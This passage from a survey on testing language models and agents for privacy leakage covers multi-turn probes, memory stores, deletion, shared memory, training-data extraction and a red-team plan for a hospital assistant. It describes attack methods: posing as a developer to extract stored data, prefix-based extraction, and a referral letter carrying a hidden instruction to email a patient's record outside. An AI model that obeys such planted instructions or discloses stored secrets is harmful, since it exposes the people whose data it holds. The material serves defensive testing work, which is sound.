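| Das and colleagues, reactive probe | A probe that takes each opening as it comes | Average risk per turn so far | Near the start |
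| Sharma and colleagues | A cooperating agent | Share of inappropriate details stated in that turn | Turn 1 or 2 |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | A script | First disclosures of one secret | Turns 2 and 3 |

Part of the difference comes from how the sender behaves. A planning probe spends its opening turns on harmless subjects, so an early leak is unlikely. An agent applying for a loan explains its client's circumstances at once, revealing most of the information it should have withheld. Models also differ in when they leak. In the October version of *MAGPIE*, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had often leaked much of their private information by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick leaked later.

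The script can also determine when in the conversation a secret leaks. In the conversations that Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted, agents disclosed the secret in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for every other kind of turn. If the requests for confirmation were moved to the end, disclosures would probably peak there too.

The figures also measure different things. Das and colleagues calculated the average risk per turn from Pₜ, the share of conversations that had leaked by turn t:

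average risk per turn = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose half the conversations have leaked by turn 20 and none leak after that. The formula gives an average risk of 3.4% at turn 20 and 0.7% at turn 100. The risk of a new leak is zero after turn 20, but the average declines slowly because it still includes the early turns. A peak at 10 to 20 turns therefore does not mean that those turns were the most dangerous.

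Das and colleagues suggest that leaks become rarer because the agent grows more cautious or the probe runs out of ideas. The rate would also fall if neither changed but some agents were more likely to leak than others. For example, if ten of 20 agents have a 20% chance of leaking at every turn and the other ten never leak, the leak rate at the first turn is 10%. By the eleventh turn, about nine of the leaky agents have already leaked, and the rate among those that have not yet leaked is about 2%. By then, about 45% of all agents have leaked, and the share reaches 49% by turn 20.

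The total can only rise, because nobody can take back a disclosure. A falling rate means that it rises more slowly. Ogundoyin and Ikram's counts from 970 conversations of 20 turns show both trends:

| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn | Share of conversations that have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 2% |
| 2 to 3 | 188 | 94 | 21% |
| 4 to 5 | 16 | 8 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 3.8 | 25% |
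| 11 to 20 | 69 | 6.9 | 32% |

A single-turn test would have found 19 of the 311 leaks. A test that stopped after ten turns, when leaks had become rare, would still have missed 69.

Leakage rates for single turns can also include repeated disclosures. In *Loose Lips*, the rate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking peaked at about 4.6% in the second turn and fell to 1.3% by the sixth. The rates for the individual turns add up to far more than the whole conversation's rate of about 4.9%, so they must include many details that the agent had already given.

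Sharma and colleagues also compared one-turn and six-turn conversations in three models. Without privacy instructions, leakage rose from about 1.6% in one turn to 4.9% in six in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and from about 0.55% to 0.77% in Llama 3.1 8B. It stayed at about 2.4% in Qwen3-8B-Thinking. (These rates are ten times too high in the paper's table.) An instruction to respect the context of each detail reduced the six-turn rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to 2.8%.

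Even the tripling may not be due entirely to the longer conversation. The researchers compared the opening turns of short and long conversations with the same agents and task, and found that only about 10% of the leaked details were the same. Chance therefore determines much of what leaks in an opening turn, so six separate one-turn conversations would also have exposed more details than one.

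## Secrets carried from one conversation to another

Information that a user gives an assistant can persist after the conversation ends. Many assistants keep notes about the user in a memory store and add relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. Some companies also train the next version of a model on logged conversations, which can put a user's words into its weights. Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that she is pregnant. The assistant could draw on a stored note and mention the pregnancy in an email it drafts to her employer in May, and a model trained on the March conversation could, in principle, reveal it to a stranger. A tester who uses only one session will find neither leak.

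### Planting a secret in stored memory

For *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), a study from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted canaries in an assistant's memory. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a public benchmark. Each history comes with a question that the assistant can answer only by remembering what the user said. They added three canaries to each history, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a correct one is almost certainly not a guess.

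The system stored each history as full messages, as key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. In a new session, it retrieved the one, three or six entries closest to the question and added them to the model's input. The researchers asked for the code directly, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and posed as a developer who wanted a dump of the stored data. They used two measures:

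personalisation recall = questions answered correctly / questions asked

extraction rate = canaries reproduced exactly / canaries planted

An answer counted as correct if it contained all the important words of the expected answer or scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure of similarity. The table gives averages over the three retrieval settings.

| Stored form | Recall, Gemma 3 12B | Extraction, Gemma 3 12B | Recall, GPT-4o-mini | Extraction, GPT-4o-mini |
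|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

When full messages were stored, retrieving more entries helped both the user and the attacker. When Gemma received six entries instead of one, recall rose from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%. Storing only key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered recall by about five percentage points.

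That trade-off probably doesn't extend to most real secrets. A summary can drop a random code because it isn't useful information about the user, but it is likely to mention a pregnancy or a diagnosis. The researchers' breakdown of recall is consistent with this. As the summaries got shorter, Gemma's recall of facts that depend on an exact string fell from 40% to 32%, while its recall of facts that it could paraphrase hardly changed.

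The amount of leakage also depended on the question. On 100 of the histories stored as full messages, GPT-4o-mini revealed 66% of the codes when asked directly, 49% when asked what it remembered, and none when the questioner claimed to be a developer. A test using only the developer prompt, which was the most aggressive, would have found no leakage.

As in *PrivDrift*, the user asking had supplied the secret themselves, so the extraction rate measures what the store makes available, not what reaches other people.

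### Deleting the secret and asking again

Chen and colleagues then used 50 histories to compare four ways of deleting the code against a baseline of no deletion. They measured extraction from the original messages and from the summaries separately, and reported the higher figure.

| Treatment | Gemma, full messages | Gemma, key facts | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 79% | 21% | 20% |
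| Remove the code from the original messages only | 0% | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrite the summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the code from every copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code with "redacted" in every copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cleaning the original messages had no effect on the summaries. The share of codes recovered from the summaries was 21% both before deletion and after it, as the second row shows. The zeros are encouraging, though with 50 histories the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Software can also find every copy of an exact code much more easily than every paraphrase of a diagnosis.

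In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that had never received the secret. For each of 200 invented users, they gave one agent a message containing a secret and then deleted it, and gave a matched agent a neutral message. When asked once, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents that had received the secrets revealed 136 of the 200, and the matched agents revealed none, so guessing cannot explain the recoveries. The 68% rate is less informative about real products, because the agent's summary copied its messages word for word and was therefore certain to retain the secret.

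Models can also leak a secret that is stored in pieces. In another experiment, the memory held the three parts of a code in separate notes, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models rebuilt the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced the full code, but the models usually still disclosed the other two parts.

The scoring program missed some of these leaks because the prompt asked for answers in a format it could not read. It recorded no leaks for Mistral or Phi-3, although 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104 contained the secret. Testing can also write a secret back into memory. In the 76 cases where Qwen had revealed the secret, it repeated it in a fresh session 64 times when its answer had not been saved to memory and all 76 times when it had. A tester should therefore run each probe on a separate copy of the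 memory store.

Users normally ask for deletion in ordinary language, and the assistant has to work out what to remove. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds 135 such requests to 50 long dialogues. It also includes a version of each dialogue without the requests, so that a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored. None of the six memory systems tested fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests.

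That standard is strict, because a deletion request counts as failed if the system gives even one wrong answer about the deleted fact, a similar new fact or an unrelated one. On plain questions about the deleted facts alone, the memory systems succeeded in 7% to 41% of cases. Several could not act on a deletion request, and the simplest one stored it as an ordinary message. Another system, LangMem, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

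Deleting a fact completely may still leave enough evidence to work it out. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MemLeak*, deleted facts from the memories of invented users. In systems that really delete entries, direct questions then recovered fewer than 1% of the facts, but 18.3% could be worked out from related notes and 12.0% from photographs that the system had kept for other reasons. In one case, a model worked out a deleted preference for diving in warm water from pictures that included a dive watch and a coral reef. The recovery rate was zero without photographs and 0.3% with another user's photographs, so the evidence came from the user's own pictures.

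*MemCut* (2026) reports much higher rates. When the message that disclosed a fact was deleted, the remaining data was still enough to recover it in 85% to 99% of cases. The supporting evidence was spread over many sessions, which may explain the difference. Assistants answered fewer questions about the deleted facts, so a tester who only questioned the assistant would have overestimated how much the deletion removed.

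### Memory that several people share

Staff in an office or members of a family may share one assistant and one memory store, so one person's words can reach another without any attack on an account. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 invented histories from hospitals, offices, schools and homes, each involving about 13 people. In a medical history, for example, a relative may learn the time of a patient's appointment but not the laboratory results. The assistant receives the access rules and the identity of the person asking. These are GPT-5.4's results for the office histories:

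| Memory system | Proper requests answered | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Simple retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

Mem0 had the fewest access failures, but it also answered fewer than half of the proper requests. The failure rates may overstate leakage because they include some harmless replies. For example, if an outsider asks for a protected fact and the assistant says it has no record of it, that counts as an access failure even though the outsider has learned nothing.

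Gupta and colleagues tested assistants shared by coworkers. Adding memory made the assistants better at leaving out details that did not suit the task, but it also let more information reach users who should not have had it.

Some of these leaks begin when the system searches its stored memory, before the model writes anything. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 44% of 164 searches that the access rules should have blocked still returned a stored entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that traced disclosures between users to a search over all users' pooled entries. A tester who can see the search results will catch such failures even when the model doesn't repeat what it received.

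Careful design can keep leakage low. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory with two separate writers. The writer that handles private material can save notes only to its owner's part of the store. The researchers planted private facts in files that agents might open, then checked the store itself. At most 0.02% of their checks found a private fact where another user could read it. However, agents using this system opened the planted files in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so many of the facts may never have had a chance to leak. Users' formatting preferences, which are less sensitive, reached other users' memories more often, at rates of 0.9% to 4.8% in the main comparisons.

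A private memory store can also leak, if a note about one part of a user's life affects a reply about another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses 200 test cases of this kind from the PersistBench benchmark.

### Training on logged conversations

Companies often train their task bots, which do jobs such as booking a table, on recent dialogues to update them. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what such a bot can leak from these dialogues. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 dialogues about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services.

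At every turn, the bot first writes a dialogue state, a structured record of what the user wants, such as an Italian restaurant in the town centre. It searches a database with this record and then writes its reply. In this kind of training, the loss covers the bot's own output but not the user's messages, so the researchers tried to extract the states.

In the harder version of the test, the researchers gave the bot only the label that begins a state and drew 10,000 samples. Of the distinct states produced, 336 (14%) matched the training data. The researchers then ranked the outputs by comparing how predictable each state was after the label with how predictable it was on its own, and 42% of the top 100 were correct. In the easier version, they supplied part of a real state and asked for the rest. This recovered thousands of states, and in the best case more than 70% of the 100 top-ranked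 outputs were correct.

A state counted as correct if it matched a training state or formed part of one. This rule makes chance matches likely. One recovered state was a train booking for two people on a Friday. There are only 56 combinations of a day of the week and a party of up to eight, and a collection of this size probably contains most of them. The correct states in the harder version contained only about two details on average. The researchers also scored individual values, such as a restaurant's name, and counted a value as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training data. They did not report how often a bot trained on other dialogues would have scored a match, so it is unclear how much of the success came from memorisation.

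Most details in a dialogue state come from what the user has just typed, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that fine-tuned models hardly memorise random codes that they can copy from their input. The bot may therefore have learned which bookings are common more than it memorised particular customers. Zhang and colleagues themselves propose training bots to copy values from the conversation to protect privacy.

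A longer prefix usually makes web text easier to extract, but here precision fell as the supplied part of a state grew, and recovered only once that part contained more than six details. The researchers give two reasons. The training data repeats each detail in the state for every later turn, so the first detail in a ten-turn dialogue may appear ten times and the last only once. Dialogues also branch, because customers who have made the same choices so far may want different things next. With longer prefixes, the bot ranked the correct type of detail first in up to 70% of cases, but the correct value first in only 20% to 30%.

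The attack needs the bot's token probabilities, but an ordinary customer sees only the final replies. The easier version also needs part of someone's record. But a company that also trains its bot on users' messages could expose text that this bot never learned to produce.

### A test with two accounts

A tester can look for both kinds of leak without access to the store or the weights. In an invented example, a tester opens accounts A and B on a pharmacy chain's customer chatbot. From account A, the tester writes, "My locker code at the Harrow Lane branch is 70418263." The tester also generates a decoy code, 51960374, in the same way as the first, but never enters it anywhere.

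Next, the tester opens a new session in account A and asks for the locker code, to find out whether the chatbot has stored it. From account B, the tester asks for the Harrow Lane locker code, and then asks more generally what the chatbot knows about lockers there. The tester must never type either code into account B. The tester searches all the chatbot's replies to account B for both codes, and repeats the questions after each announced update of the model.

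| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| B receives A's code within minutes | The accounts share a memory store or some other part of the system, since the company has had no time to retrain the model |
| B receives A's code only after a model update | The company may have trained the model on A's conversation, but a change to the memory system could also explain it |
| B receives neither code, and A can retrieve its own | The chatbot stored the code, but these questions did not bring it across |
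| B receives neither code, and A cannot retrieve its own | The chatbot may never have stored the code, so the test says little about whether accounts share memory |
| B receives the decoy | The test is faulty: the decoy may have entered the system by accident, or the detector may be wrong |

Even if the chatbot invents 1,000 eight-digit codes for B, the chance that one of them matches A's is about one in 100,000, so a single match is strong evidence of a leak. Such a leak is also clearly improper, because B is a different customer with no right to A's code. If B receives the code, the tester can delete it from account A and ask for it again from both accounts to find out whether deletion removes every copy.

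A negative result is much stronger evidence against leakage through shared memory than against leakage through training. The company may not have trained on A's conversation, and a model is unlikely to memorise a code that appears once among millions of messages. If the company trains only on the chatbot's replies, training also does little to make the model memorise a code that A typed, even if the chatbot repeats it. Planting many codes, each in several conversations, would improve the chance of detecting memorisation. The developer can run a much more sensitive test by adding canaries to the logs before training and measuring their exposure afterwards.

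## What each kind of test detects, and how to compare them fairly

Each kind of test detects only certain failures. A test with two accounts can show that a pharmacy chain's chatbot passes codes between customers, but not that its model can recite a walking-club notice from its training data.

| Failure | Tests that can detect it | Tests likely to miss it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall: the model continues a training text word for word | Prefix test, canary exposure | Ordinary conversation with a chat model | Chat training can stop a model from reciting text it has stored |
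| Recall by association: the model gives Joan Tilley's memorised number in a new sentence | Direct questions in several wordings | Prefix test | The model may link the number to her name but not to the original wording |
| Re-disclosure from context: the assistant tells a caller her neighbour's diagnosis | Single-turn or multi-turn test with a planted secret and a specified recipient | Any test of the weights alone | The secret is only in the input |
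| Inference from fragments: several vague replies together reveal the diagnosis | Multi-turn test scored on the whole conversation | Detector that reads one reply at a time | No single reply contains the secret |
| Refusal that weakens over turns | Adaptive probe with the history kept | Single prompts | The later replies depend on the earlier ones |
| Carry-over between sessions | Test with two sessions or two accounts | Any test within one session | The secret comes from an earlier session |

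Some failures can appear in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Comparing the two leak rates directly doesn't show which kind of test finds more of them.

### More attempts find more leaks

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant reveals a customer's diagnosis in 2% of its replies, whatever came before. A tester who asks once about each of 1,000 customers will find about 20 leaks. With a ten-turn conversation about each customer, the tester will find about 183, because

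1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 0.183

The leak rate per customer has risen from 2% to 18.3% only because the tester asked ten times as often, and the earlier turns had no effect on the assistant.

The formula, which also applies to repeated sampling of a memorised passage, assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the assistant always leaks the diagnoses of 2% of customers and never leaks the others, ten attempts will find the same 2% as one. Real systems usually fall between these extremes, so a tester has to measure a fair baseline rather than calculate it from the single-turn rate.

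*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repetition without any conversation. Models were given long lists of stored facts about invented people and asked to write messages to recipients such as a financial adviser. When GPT-5 wrote one message for each of 40 tasks, it improperly revealed 9.6% of the facts at least once. When it wrote five messages for each task, it revealed 25.1%. If every fact had had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would have revealed 39.6%. The lower measured figure suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others rarely did.

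*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that near-identical prompts, independent samples and adaptive attacks produce different curves as the number of attempts grows. It recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test, because a tester who chooses afterwards can pick the number that gives the best-looking result.

### Separating attempts, wording and history

A multi-turn test usually differs from a single prompt in three ways. It makes more attempts, words them differently, and lets the model see earlier turns. A tester can separate these effects by adding one at a time, as in this example with invented leak rates:

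| Test | What it adds | Customers whose diagnosis leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, sent once | | 2% |
| The same prompt in ten fresh conversations | More attempts | 9% |
| Ten different prompts, each in a fresh conversation | Varied wording | 21% |
| Ten messages in one conversation | Earlier turns | 26% |

The multi-turn conversation detects 13 times as many leaks as the single prompt, an increase of 24 percentage points, but only five of those points depend on the model seeing earlier turns.

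This comparison isn't exact, because prompts that have to make sense alone can't be identical to the messages in a conversation. The tester should therefore also send the conversation's ten messages separately, clearing the history each time. This control keeps the wording the same, but it can exaggerate the value of a conversation, because a follow-up such as "And is that for his diabetes?" means little on its own.

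Suppose the control with cleared history finds leaks for 14% of customers. A developer deciding how much history to keep should compare 26% with 14%, because the product's users will send follow-ups of this kind. To decide whether multi-turn testing is worth the cost, the developer should compare 26% with 21%, the rate that well-written single prompts can achieve.

A tester can send each message from an adaptive probe to the assistant in a new conversation. The probe can still base its messages on earlier replies, but the assistant receives only the current message.

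Each version of the test needs the same number of replies, the same limit on their length, the same detector and the same model. It should also use the same secrets, since some leak more easily than others. If each version used a separate group of 200 customers, a gap of five percentage points between them could easily be due to chance.

The tester also has to decide which replies to score. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use stored memories, takes a question from its single-turn test and puts it at the end of a conversation with three to five user turns. It measures how often the model fails on that final question and how often it fails at any turn. The final-turn rate can be compared directly with the single-turn rate, because both score one reply to the same question. The any-turn rate is a better measure of the risk in the whole conversation, but it also reflects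 the larger number of replies scored.

### What varied prompts and several models add

Several separate prompts can find far more memorised data than one prompt does, even if the model never sees an earlier turn. *PII-Scope* (2024) measured this for email addresses that GPT-J-6B might have memorised. Its single-prompt rate is that of the best prompt, so a typical prompt did worse.

| Content of the prompt | Attempts per person | Best single prompt | At least one success |
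|---|---|---|---|
| The training text just before the address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% |
| The person's name in a set phrase | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| The name, after examples of other people's addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| The name, after training text about someone else | 256 | 8.8% | 26.0% |

The prompts that contained examples or text about someone else used greedy decoding, so their gains came entirely from variation in the prompts. The other two methods used four versions of the prompt and drew 64 random samples for each.

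These rates include any correct guesses, which become more likely over hundreds of attempts. *PII-Scope* warns against ranking methods by these results, even with equal numbers of attempts, because each method is very sensitive to its settings. The same problem arises if a tester compares a carefully tuned conversation with careless single prompts.

A tester can also learn from earlier successes without holding a conversation. In another experiment, the researchers used known pairs of names and addresses to tune an input that made GPT-J more likely to give addresses. They added each newly extracted address to the known pairs and tuned the input again, for ten rounds. The average extraction rate rose from 4.0–7.3%, depending on the phrase, to 8.3–10.5%. This tuning requires access to the model's weights.

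*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measured how much more verbatim text an attacker can extract by combining prompts and models. The study ran prefix tests on Pythia models with 100,000 training passages and counted a passage as extracted if any attempt produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Combining prefixes of different lengths extracted more passages than the longest prefix alone, because some passages came out only after a shorter prefix. Each shorter prefix was the end of a longer one, so an attacker who had the longest prefix needed no further information.

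Combining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, found over 1.5 times as many passages as the best single checkpoint. Combining any two of three kinds of variation (prefix length, model size and checkpoint) gave two to three times the extraction rate of the basic test, and combining all three raised it further. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combined attacks on the model trained without duplicates still extracted about as much as the best single attack on the model trained with them.

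Guessing can't explain these gains on 50-token passages, but it is a greater concern for the 2,000 personal details that More and colleagues also tested. The best single model produced 22.16% of the details, compared with 30.97% for several model sizes combined and 33.07% for several checkpoints combined. A detail counted if it appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens, so each additional model added another chance of a match by luck or by copying from the prompt.

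These results also matter for tests of commercial products, because companies often update their models. If a tester runs single prompts in March and conversations in May, an update in April could look like an effect of the conversation.

### Counting the prompts that elicit a passage

Most extraction tests ask whether at least one prompt works. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, proposed counting how many different prefixes make a model produce a passage, on the theory that a firmly memorised passage can be reached in many ways. Their test treats a passage as memorised if a search finds at least this many prefixes:

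required prefixes = memorisation score × length in tokens, rounded up

The memorisation score is high if the model continues the passage correctly and confidently from a short opening. A 20-token quotation with a score of 0.15 needs three prefixes. The search for prefixes requires access to the model's weights. It starts from random text and changes it until the model outputs the passage. Two prefixes count separately only if a measure of meaning rates them as different enough.

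By this test, Pythia 6.9B had memorised about 84% of 95 famous quotations. After the researchers changed at most two words in each quotation, only three of the 95 altered versions counted as memorised. For 94 of the altered versions, at least one search produced the original quotation instead. Searches for 1,000 random token sequences never succeeded. These controls are good evidence that the search doesn't just make a model output whatever text the tester chooses.

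The paper also reports that searches succeeded far more often for memorised passages than for others (90% compared with 10% on Pythia 6.9B). This is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had used the success of the same searches to decide which passages were memorised.

Oddly, the formula also requires fewer prefixes for a passage with a weak memorisation score, so a passage needs the least confirmation where the other evidence is weakest. A 20-token quotation with a score of 0.04 needs only one prefix, which makes the test no stricter than an ordinary search for any prompt that works.

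The number of prefixes that elicit a passage could still help a tester judge how much a negative result means. A passage with many such prefixes is more likely to appear within a small number of varied prompts, while one with few could easily be missed. But most of the prefixes that the search found had little connection in meaning with the quotations, so the count is a poor guide to what ordinary users would receive.

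### One reply compared with a whole exchange

For supplied context, the study of drafted replies by Xiao and colleagues allows a comparison of the two kinds of test. These are the average shares of secrets guessed exactly:

| Instruction to the model | First reply only | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy instruction | 27.4% | 33.6% |
| Leave the secret out | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Be vague | 13.7% | 25.5% |
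| Invent a reason | 15.2% | 19.1% |

Testing only the first replies would have missed almost half of the leaks when the model was supposed to leave the secret out. It would also have made vagueness look slightly safer than an invented reason, although vagueness was clearly less safe over the whole exchange. The largest increase for any one model was 17.7 percentage points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro when told to be vague, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 16.3.

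However, the four instructions ranked in the same order on average in both tests when scored on the researchers' combined measure of privacy and usefulness. A developer who used that score to choose an instruction would have made the same choice without any follow-up questions.

The study also didn't control for the number of replies. The guesser read one reply in the first test and three in the second, so some of the increase could come from the extra text alone. If each of three vague replies had an independent 13.7% chance of revealing a secret, 35.7% of secrets would leak, which is more than the 25.5% observed. Independence is unrealistic, because some scenarios make the secret much easier to infer than others, but the calculation shows that the increase alone can't establish that conversation had an effect.

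For a fair control, the researchers could have the model write three separate replies to the original message and show the guesser all three. The follow-up questions might also contain clues, so a second control could show the guesser those questions without the model's answers. If the guesser still learned more from the whole exchange than from either control, the conversation itself would be the likely cause.

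### Experiments with equal numbers of messages

Few experiments compare conversations with separate prompts on equal terms. Khaderi and colleagues came closest, by sending the same ten messages with the history kept or cleared. They also matched the conversations in pairs, with the same opening text and random numbers, and limited every reply to 64 tokens. With retrieval, keeping the history increased leakage several-fold, but without retrieval it had no consistent effect. So whether a conversation extracts more than the same messages sent separately depends on what else is in the model's input.

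This experiment isolates the effect of conversation history, but it can't separate the effect of making more attempts from the effect of varying the wording, because no version repeated one message ten times. The messages also always came in the same order, so a leak at the eighth turn could be due to the wording of the eighth message or to the length of the conversation. The tester would have to shuffle the messages to find out which.

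There is less evidence about adaptive probes, because Das and colleagues did not send their probe's messages to fresh copies of the agent. An average over several attacks can also hide large differences between them. In *APort Vault* (2026), which tested attacks on payment agents, nearly all the advantage of multi-turn attacks came from one technique.

Tests across several sessions need a different control, because the tasks may change while the memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory. Over this period, the number of emails grew and their subjects became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Without the memory-free assistant for comparison, a tester might have blamed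 the memory for the whole increase.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers gave the assistant the same set of requests after different numbers of earlier tasks, without saving the requests to its memory. They ran each request with and without the memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the reply without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry. The rate of such replies tended to rise as the memory grew. This rate includes leaks of private information but also other failures, such as promises the assistant had no authority to make.

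With this method, two replies can differ by chance. If 10% of replies are unsafe with or without memory, 9% of independent pairs will have an unsafe reply with memory and a safe one without it. Tracing the unsafe content to a stored entry should remove many of the cases wrongly attributed to memory. The tester can also count the pairs where only the reply without memory is unsafe, to see how often pairs differ by chance.

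### Advantages of single-turn tests

Single-turn tests require less computation. If each message and its reply total 100 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens for ten separate prompts but 5,500 for a ten-turn conversation, because it receives all the earlier turns again each time. Some systems avoid part of this work by storing intermediate results. An adaptive probe also requires running a second model.

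Sending one prompt per record lets a tester check more records with the same number of messages, which matters when only a few records can leak. Suppose a model has memorised one record in 1,000, and a single prompt elicits a memorised record half the time. A tester who sends one prompt for each of 10,000 records will find about five leaks. If the tester instead uses the 10,000 messages for ten-turn conversations about 1,000 records, the expected number of leaks is at most one, even if every conversation about a memorised record succeeds. When there are plenty of records to test, conversations find more leaks per message only if earlier turns make later leaks more likely.

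Single-turn tests are also easier to repeat. A fixed set of prompts with greedy decoding should give the same results each time on the same model, so a developer can attribute a change in the results to a change in the model. An adaptive probe may send different messages on every run, and replacing the probe with a newer model changes the test.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), calls single-turn attacks ideal for applications that have no memory and don't use conversation history. For other applications, it warns that some attacks work only after several turns. In one study it describes, human testers were much better at finding such attacks than the automated methods tested, so an automated multi-turn test that finds nothing may have missed leaks.

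Single-turn methods such as exposure scoring can also detect memorised text that never comes out in conversation. Chat formatting alone can hide such text. Chat applications put special markers around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. When Dang and Mohaisen tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they classified 89.5% of the famous quotations as memorised without these markers and 20.0% with them. For Qwen3 14B, adding the markers lowered the figure from 82.1% to 68.4%. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the lower figures don't mean that the models had stored less. A developer who plans to release the weights should test without the markers, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. For a hosted chatbot whose users can't remove the markers, the results with them are a better guide to what could leak.

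## What a red-team test for leakage should include

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency NIST, defines AI red-teaming as a structured exercise in which testers probe an AI system for flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. Chat training and filters can hide text that a model has stored, so testers should attack the model alone as well as the finished product. Lee likewise recommends red-teaming "the system and its components" in the 2024 talk *Training data extraction*.

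Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers questions from patients and staff. Its developers fine-tuned the model on old clinic letters. The assistant also retrieves passages from patients' records, keeps notes on each user between sessions, and can send emails.

### Planting secrets that reveal their source

Testers first list every place where the assistant could find private data and decide who may receive that data. They then plant a different secret in each place.

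| Place | Planted secret | May receive it | Must not receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Reference numbers in 200 invented clinic letters | Nobody, because the assistant should look letters up instead of reciting them | All users |
| Instructions | An on-call consultant's mobile number | Ward staff | Patients |
| Document store | Ruth Calloway's record, with her epilepsy and an eight-digit code | Ruth and the neurology team | Other patients and departments |
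| Stored memory | Imran Sayle's remark that he drinks heavily, with another code | Imran | His wife, who has her own account |
| Conversation history | A code that a nurse types at a shared terminal | That nurse | The next person to log in |

The codes are almost impossible to guess, and each appears in only one place, so a leaked code identifies its source. The test also includes medical facts because a summary may drop a random code but keep a diagnosis.

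Testers can't always tell from a leaked code alone how it reached the user. If a neurology nurse asks about Ruth on Monday, the assistant may save a note containing Ruth's code. Another user could then receive the code from the memory store on Tuesday, although it originally came from the document store. Testers should therefore record the passages and notes that the assistant received before each reply.

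Every secret needs a decoy, so that testers can estimate how often the assistant would guess the secret without having seen it. For a code, the decoy is another random code. For Ruth's epilepsy, the testers create a similar patient whose record contains no diagnosis and count how often the assistant suggests that she has epilepsy. The decoy patient must have a record, because otherwise the assistant may reply that it cannot find her, which would make guessing look rarer than it is.

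The developers have to add the invented letters before fine-tuning, and the reference numbers should not appear in the training inputs, because the model could learn to copy them from there. The developers should also hold back a matching set of letters for membership inference. Testers who start after fine-tuning have to run prefix tests on real letters, which requires much stricter handling of the outputs.

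### Single prompts, conversations and ordinary work

The testers start with single prompts to the model alone, with retrieval off and the memory store empty. They give it the openings of the planted letters, ask for the reference numbers in several wordings, and sample each prompt repeatedly. Any planted number that appears must have come from the weights. They then send single questions to the complete assistant from accounts with different permissions.

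The test should also include multi-turn conversations. A fixed script of ten messages makes it easy to compare versions of the assistant. In an adaptive probe, the questioner can play Ruth's neighbour, starting with visiting hours and working towards why Ruth was admitted. As a control, the testers send the same messages in fresh conversations. A test with two accounts checks whether Imran's remark in one reaches his wife in the other.

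An attack can also come from a document. The testers could add a referral letter containing an instruction to email Ruth's record to an outside address, then ask the assistant to summarise the letter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run by government AI institutes that included such attacks. Some agents treated the hidden instruction as ordinary text, so a crude instruction may fail where a more realistic one would work.

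The test should also include ordinary requests. For example, a clerk might ask the assistant to email tomorrow's list of passengers to a taxi company, which needs names and collection times but not diagnoses. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 routine office and service tasks. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran the study jointly, and each built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model. Only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test system.

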